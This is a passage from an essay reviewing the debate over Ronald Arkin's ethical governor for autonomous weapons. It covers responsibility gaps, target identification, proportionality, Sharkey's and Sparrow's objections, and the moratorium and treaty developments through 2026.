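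Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, would base responsibility on consent instead. They propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high enough standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robots do, even with no other causal link to it, in return for the prestige of the office. This would ensure that someone answers for each death, but it could mean punishing a person who did nothing wrong. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among many people. This is closer to the approach of Arkin, who also assigns responsibility according to what each person contributed.

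Arkin's stronger defence is that his robot differs greatly from Sparrow's aircraft, which has reasons of its own for killing prisoners, because his robot acts on rules that people wrote. If it kills because a rule was missing or a threshold was too low, it seems fair to ask the people who wrote the rules or set the threshold to explain their choice. For errors of this kind, being able to inspect the design answers a good part of Sparrow's objection.

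It does much less for errors of perception. If the robot mistakes a surrendering soldier for an attacker, the governor may apply every rule correctly and still allow the shot. Arkin's ban on opaque learning covers only the ethical components, so a neural network could still supply the classification they rely on. An opinion piece in the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft makes this complaint about more recent targeting systems, arguing that officers who approve a target suggested by deep learning are endorsing a recommendation whose basis they cannot inspect.

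But an officer can be responsible for a risk without understanding every classification the robot makes. An artillery officer cannot say where each shell will land, but knows roughly how far shells stray. If testing had shown how often the robot misidentified people in conditions like those of the mission, an officer who sent it anyway could fairly be held responsible for taking that risk. Without such figures, the officer is accepting responsibility for an unknown risk, and Sparrow's charge of unfairness is still a serious objection.

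Sparrow later put more weight on a different objection. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger in some restricted settings than critics had allowed, but argues that using such weapons disrespects the enemy soldiers they kill. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ from accepted weapons in this way. Recording who accepted responsibility could not resolve Sparrow's objection, because it would apply even if everyone agreed on whom to blame.

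The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller contends that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the gap for human soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake without committing a crime. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, accepts that the human gap exists but denies that it is inevitable, and questions whether anyone can cleanly compare the two gaps.

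*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US Defense Department institute DKI APCSS, supports Arkin's side by arguing that refusing to use AI can also be wrong. It holds commanders partly to blame for civilian harm if they keep to a slower or less discriminating human process when a tightly constrained AI system could have reduced that harm. This argument is strong if the system has been shown to reduce harm, but Sparrow's condition still applies, because a robot could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do and still cause more deaths for which nobody is responsible.

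## What did the design take for granted, and what did the 2009 book make of it?

Arkin's design depends on several assumptions about war, law and sensors that good software cannot make true. The 2007 report assumes that:

- Armed robots that choose their own targets are coming whether or not anyone approves.
- A robot will have at least as much information about the battlefield as a soldier in its place would.
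- The robot can identify a target with a known degree of certainty.
- The laws of war and rules of engagement are clear enough to write as constraints.
- Bounded morality is enough, meaning that the robot needs moral competence only in the situations its designers prepared it for.

In the report's conclusions, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), Arkin calls his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" and says "It is too early to tell whether this venture will be successful". He assumed that someone could encode the law but did not claim to have done so, and he put this task first in his list of remaining problems.

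### Should robots aim at weapons instead of people?

John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia, wanted to avoid having robots identify human targets. An operator usually controlled each armed robot's weapon. Canning, in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, calls this practice a "performance- and cost-killer" for an army that wants large numbers of armed robots. He proposed that a robot working alone find and destroy only weapons, and that an operator take over whenever the target was a person, such as an enemy commander. The robot would first warn the enemy that it was about to destroy his weapon, so that he could abandon it and live.

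Canning argued that the US military already had weapons of this kind. The Phalanx gun shoots down incoming missiles automatically, and the CAPTOR mine released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. People might die, but these systems aim at "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer".

His examples are more convincing for missiles and submarines than for rifles. *Robot Rules of War* (2007), an article on the website Military.com, describes a robot that spots an insurgent with an AK-47. The robot may destroy the rifle, and if the insurgent dies too, his death counts as collateral damage. But a shot that destroys a rifle in someone's hands will often hit the person, so the robot still needs to know whether that person is a lawful target, since a shopkeeper or a police officer may also carry a rifle. Canning's slides quote an Air Force lawyer who said that in many situations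 "legally there's no difference" between targeting the gun and targeting the person holding it. Where that is so, calling the gun the target does not lower the standard of identification.

The funeral and Apache scenarios show that Arkin's robots would fire on people, so his design takes on the harder problem directly. Canning's rule could still be useful where a weapon stands apart from its crew, and Arkin's constraint set could include it as another prohibition.

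### Can anyone write down proportionality?

The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2007) wrote the blog post *The ethics of robot soldiers?* in response to an *Economist* article about Arkin's project. He thought more military robots were inevitable and, on balance, a very good idea. He saw little new ethics in the project, because the engineers were trying to reproduce the conduct of an ideal human soldier in a machine. Proportionality worried him because nobody has a defensible account of how the ideal soldier would judge it.

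He explains that military advantage is shorthand for whatever makes winning morally important, such as the survival of a political community or an end to genocide. Harm to civilians is mostly immediate death and destruction. These are different kinds of value with no common unit. People can recognize extreme cases and build up a practice from precedents, as common-law lawyers do, but a programmer could not copy that practice as a set of decision rules.

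Anderson adds that people face the same problem in principle. Arkin took this as an argument that the task is difficult, which leaves open whether a machine could do it. That is a fair reading, but the robot is also hard to test because people have no method of their own. After a strike, investigators can often find out whether the target was a combatant, but they have no comparable way to find out whether twelve civilian deaths were excessive. They could compare the robot's choice with the judgments of experienced commanders and lawyers, who might disagree with each other.

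Anderson also saw an opportunity here, since programming a robot would force people to state openly what they usually judge by intuition. The 2009 governor did this crudely, with necessity scores from 1 to 5. Anyone can read the scale and dispute it, but whoever assigns a score still has to make the comparison that Anderson thought nobody could justify in theory.

### Would robots make war easier to start?

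Peter Asaro, a philosopher, objected that armed robots could make leaders more willing to go to war, since fewer of their own soldiers would die. Arkin sets this objection aside, arguing that it applies to any new weapon that gives one side an advantage.

The concern that robots make it easier to go to war also applies to other weapons, but it is still serious, and it may apply to robots more strongly than to most. The robot's main advantage is that no soldier dies if it is destroyed, which also means that a government sending robots has less to fear from public anger over casualties. The ethical governor cannot help with this because it controls individual shots, not the decision to go to war.

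### From the report to the book

Arkin first turned the 2007 report into three conference papers, all published in early 2008. According to his final report to the Army, Part III, on representing ethical rules and the architecture, came out first, at a January conference in Palo Alto on technology in wartime. Part I, on motivation and philosophy, appeared at a human-robot interaction conference in Amsterdam in March. Part II, on the mathematics, appeared the same month at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, in Memphis. Three technical reports followed in 2009, on the prototypes of the responsibility advisor, the ethical governor and the ethical adaptor.

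In May 2009 Arkin published the book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, which keeps much of the report's material. Its chapters begin with the trend toward lethal robots and soldiers' failings, move on to the philosophy and the formal notation, and end with the architecture and example scenarios. The book also keeps the four main parts of the design: the governor, ethical behavioural control, the adaptor and the responsibility advisor.

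The book adds a chapter on the survey and another on a prototype. The simulations gave the robot its targets' identities, so the new material did little to test the design's assumptions about information and identification.

The book also kept the same central argument. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman, who teaches at the US Military Academy at West Point, writes that Arkin asks only that robots improve on soldiers' conduct and again relies on the Army's survey of troops in Iraq. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

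The publisher's description of the book repeats the 2007 report's list of contents almost word for word but sounds more confident, because it omits the warning that it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. It also includes praise from two of Arkin's critics. Robert Sparrow writes that nobody had yet made a more serious effort to explain how engineers could build an ethical robot. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, calls the book a "must read" while disagreeing with Arkin about the value of an artificial conscience. These comments show that serious opponents respected the book, but because the publisher chose them, they are little evidence of how widely others accepted it.

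### Sharkey's objections and Arkin's answer

Sharkey (2009) argues that robots cannot do the two things the law most requires, which are to discriminate between combatants and civilians and to ensure that their response is proportionate. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he says that a robot's sensors may detect that something is human but could reveal little else. Laboratory systems could recognize still faces, but he doubts that they would cope with moving targets in the confusion of battle or from the air. He notes that British teenagers were defeating surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

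Better cameras may answer the point about hoods, but they would not settle who counts as a civilian, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as people who do not belong to the armed forces or similar groups. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. To apply these rules, a robot has to work out people's allegiance and what they are doing, both of which may be hidden.

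Even a good recognition program could give a misleading impression of certainty. Suppose it correctly flags 95% of combatants and wrongly flags 5% of civilians. On a front line where half the people are combatants, 95% of those it flags will be combatants. In a town where one person in a hundred is a combatant, only about 16% will be, and the rest will be civilians. Arkin's threshold, τ, therefore protects civilians only if the robot's certainty estimate accounts for where the robot is and who is likely to be there.

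In 2010 the *Journal of Military Ethics* published articles by Sharkey and Arkin in the same issue. Sharkey's *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* warns that most US military plans since 2004 had envisaged moving in stages from human control to full autonomy. Sharkey argues that remotely piloted drones already showed the potential for misuse, because they could extend the range of legally questionable targeted killings. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* emphasizes the long human record of battlefield atrocities.

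A few years later, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin answered the claim that machines could never meet the legal standard. He argued that saying something cannot be built does not make it true, or there would be no supersonic aircraft or space stations. He saw no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that behave better than soldiers, and thought they could do so without the full range of human moral abilities. But he accepted that identifying targets on the spot, and recognizing people who are out of the fight, remained "profound technological challenges".

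Arkin is right that the limits of sensors in 2012 do not prove that those limits are permanent. The comparison with aircraft is weaker, because engineers' success with one hard problem is weak evidence that they will solve another. The two men are closer on when anyone may use the weapons. Arkin writes that existing law forbids their use until the weapons have demonstrated adequate discrimination and proportionality, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to deploy the robot.

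He also narrows the claim. He says ethical robots are not a short-term goal for current conflicts, which are typically counterinsurgencies. He expects them to come, after much time and effort, in wars between states and in situations narrow enough for bounded morality. This makes identification easier, as the front-line example suggests, but it also makes his evidence less relevant. The survey of soldiers' misconduct came from Iraq, and his funeral and Apache scenarios came from Afghanistan and Iraq. Both wars were counterinsurgencies, so soldiers' behavior in them may not be a good guide to how soldiers behave in a conventional war.

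Arkin's list of possible causes of war crimes raises a similar difficulty. A robot would not seek revenge or enjoy the power to kill, but two other causes on the list, unclear orders and the lack of a clearly defined enemy, could affect a robot as badly as a soldier. The list also includes outside pressure to produce a high body count, and a commander under that pressure could write more obligating constraints.

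### Arkin's support for a moratorium

In the same essay, Arkin supports a moratorium on these weapons until the technology meets international standards. Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for one in April 2013. Arkin adds that he is "not averse" to an outright ban and would not oppose one if international society chose it.

He still thinks a ban would be premature and probably unenforceable, and gives the example of the crossbow, which Pope Innocent II banned in 1139. He also accuses Human Rights Watch of inconsistency. The organization had argued that armies have a moral duty to use precision-guided weapons in cities, but called for a ban on autonomous weapons before research could show whether they would also protect civilians. Arkin suggests that if robots reduce civilian harm, armies may have a moral duty to use them too.

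Arkin's support for a moratorium is hard to reconcile with the assumption that these weapons are inevitable. States that could agree on and enforce a moratorium could presumably do the same with a ban, at least for a time. If they could do neither, a moratorium offers little protection. Arkin partly concedes this, writing that even a moratorium is hard to imagine unless the weapons clearly violate the laws of war.

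Others drew different conclusions from the same debate. Anderson and another lawyer, Matthew Waxman, opposed a ban in their essay *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In 2016, after reviewing two rounds of argument between Arkin and his critics, Sparrow concluded that the case against the weapons was still strong enough to justify prohibiting their development and use.

### Where the assumptions stand in 2025 and 2026

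In December 2025 an American colonel still described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet widespread". Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, also looks at an earlier attempt to restrain a new weapon. Before the First World War, warships had to make sure a merchant crew was safe before sinking its ship. Germany abandoned this rule for its submarines in 1915. Governments tried to restore it by treaty in 1922 and 1930, but the United States, which had supported such restrictions, ignored them in its submarine campaign against Japan. This history supports Arkin's doubts about enforcement. Bell concludes that vague principles are not enough and that governments need specific rules before a war puts them under pressure.

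At a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, but *The Science Diplomat* reported that they had not committed to a treaty. The agreement makes the future of these weapons look more like a political choice than Arkin originally assumed, though it does not show that states can stop them.

Arkin's assumption that a robot will know more than a soldier is weakest in the places where armies may most want autonomy. He expects this advantage partly because the robot can draw on remote sensors and intelligence through a military network. According to Bell, autonomous weapons appeal most where the enemy has cut communications. Without the network, the robot would have to rely on its own sensors, and its operators could not cancel an attack. Bell would allow it only limited responses in such places, under strict conditions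 programmed in advance.

On identification, Bell still treats discrimination and proportionality as tests that each weapon must pass, and does not assume that current systems pass them. Arkin's April 2026 paper on benchmarking is not a field result, because someone would still have to run such a benchmark on a real weapon.

Schieman gives reasons to doubt that the law is clear enough to encode. A computer command names a specific condition and action, while a moral rule such as "treat people with respect" covers countless situations without listing them. Many laws fall in between. "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is close to a command, but a ban on "excessive" harm is much closer to a moral rule. Schieman also points out that soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires, which he thinks machines generally cannot do. He considers getting them to understand it a hard research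 problem and leaves open whether engineers will solve it.

Since Arkin wrote, language models have become able to discuss how an abstract rule in plain English applies to a situation, which an explicit constraint set cannot do. But Arkin's answer to Sparrow depends on people being able to read the robot's rules in advance, and a language model is a neural network of the kind he ruled out for the ethical components. An army that used a language model to interpret the law would find the law easier to encode, but could no longer rely on much of Arkin's answer.

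Bounded morality seems the easiest assumption to defend, because commanders can choose where to send a robot. They could limit it to a stretch of sea with no civilian traffic or to a closed military zone. Keeping the situation within those limits is difficult once a war is under way. If refugees flee into the closed zone, the robot has to detect that conditions no longer match those its designers planned for. A robot built to deal only with soldiers and vehicles may be poorly equipped to do that.
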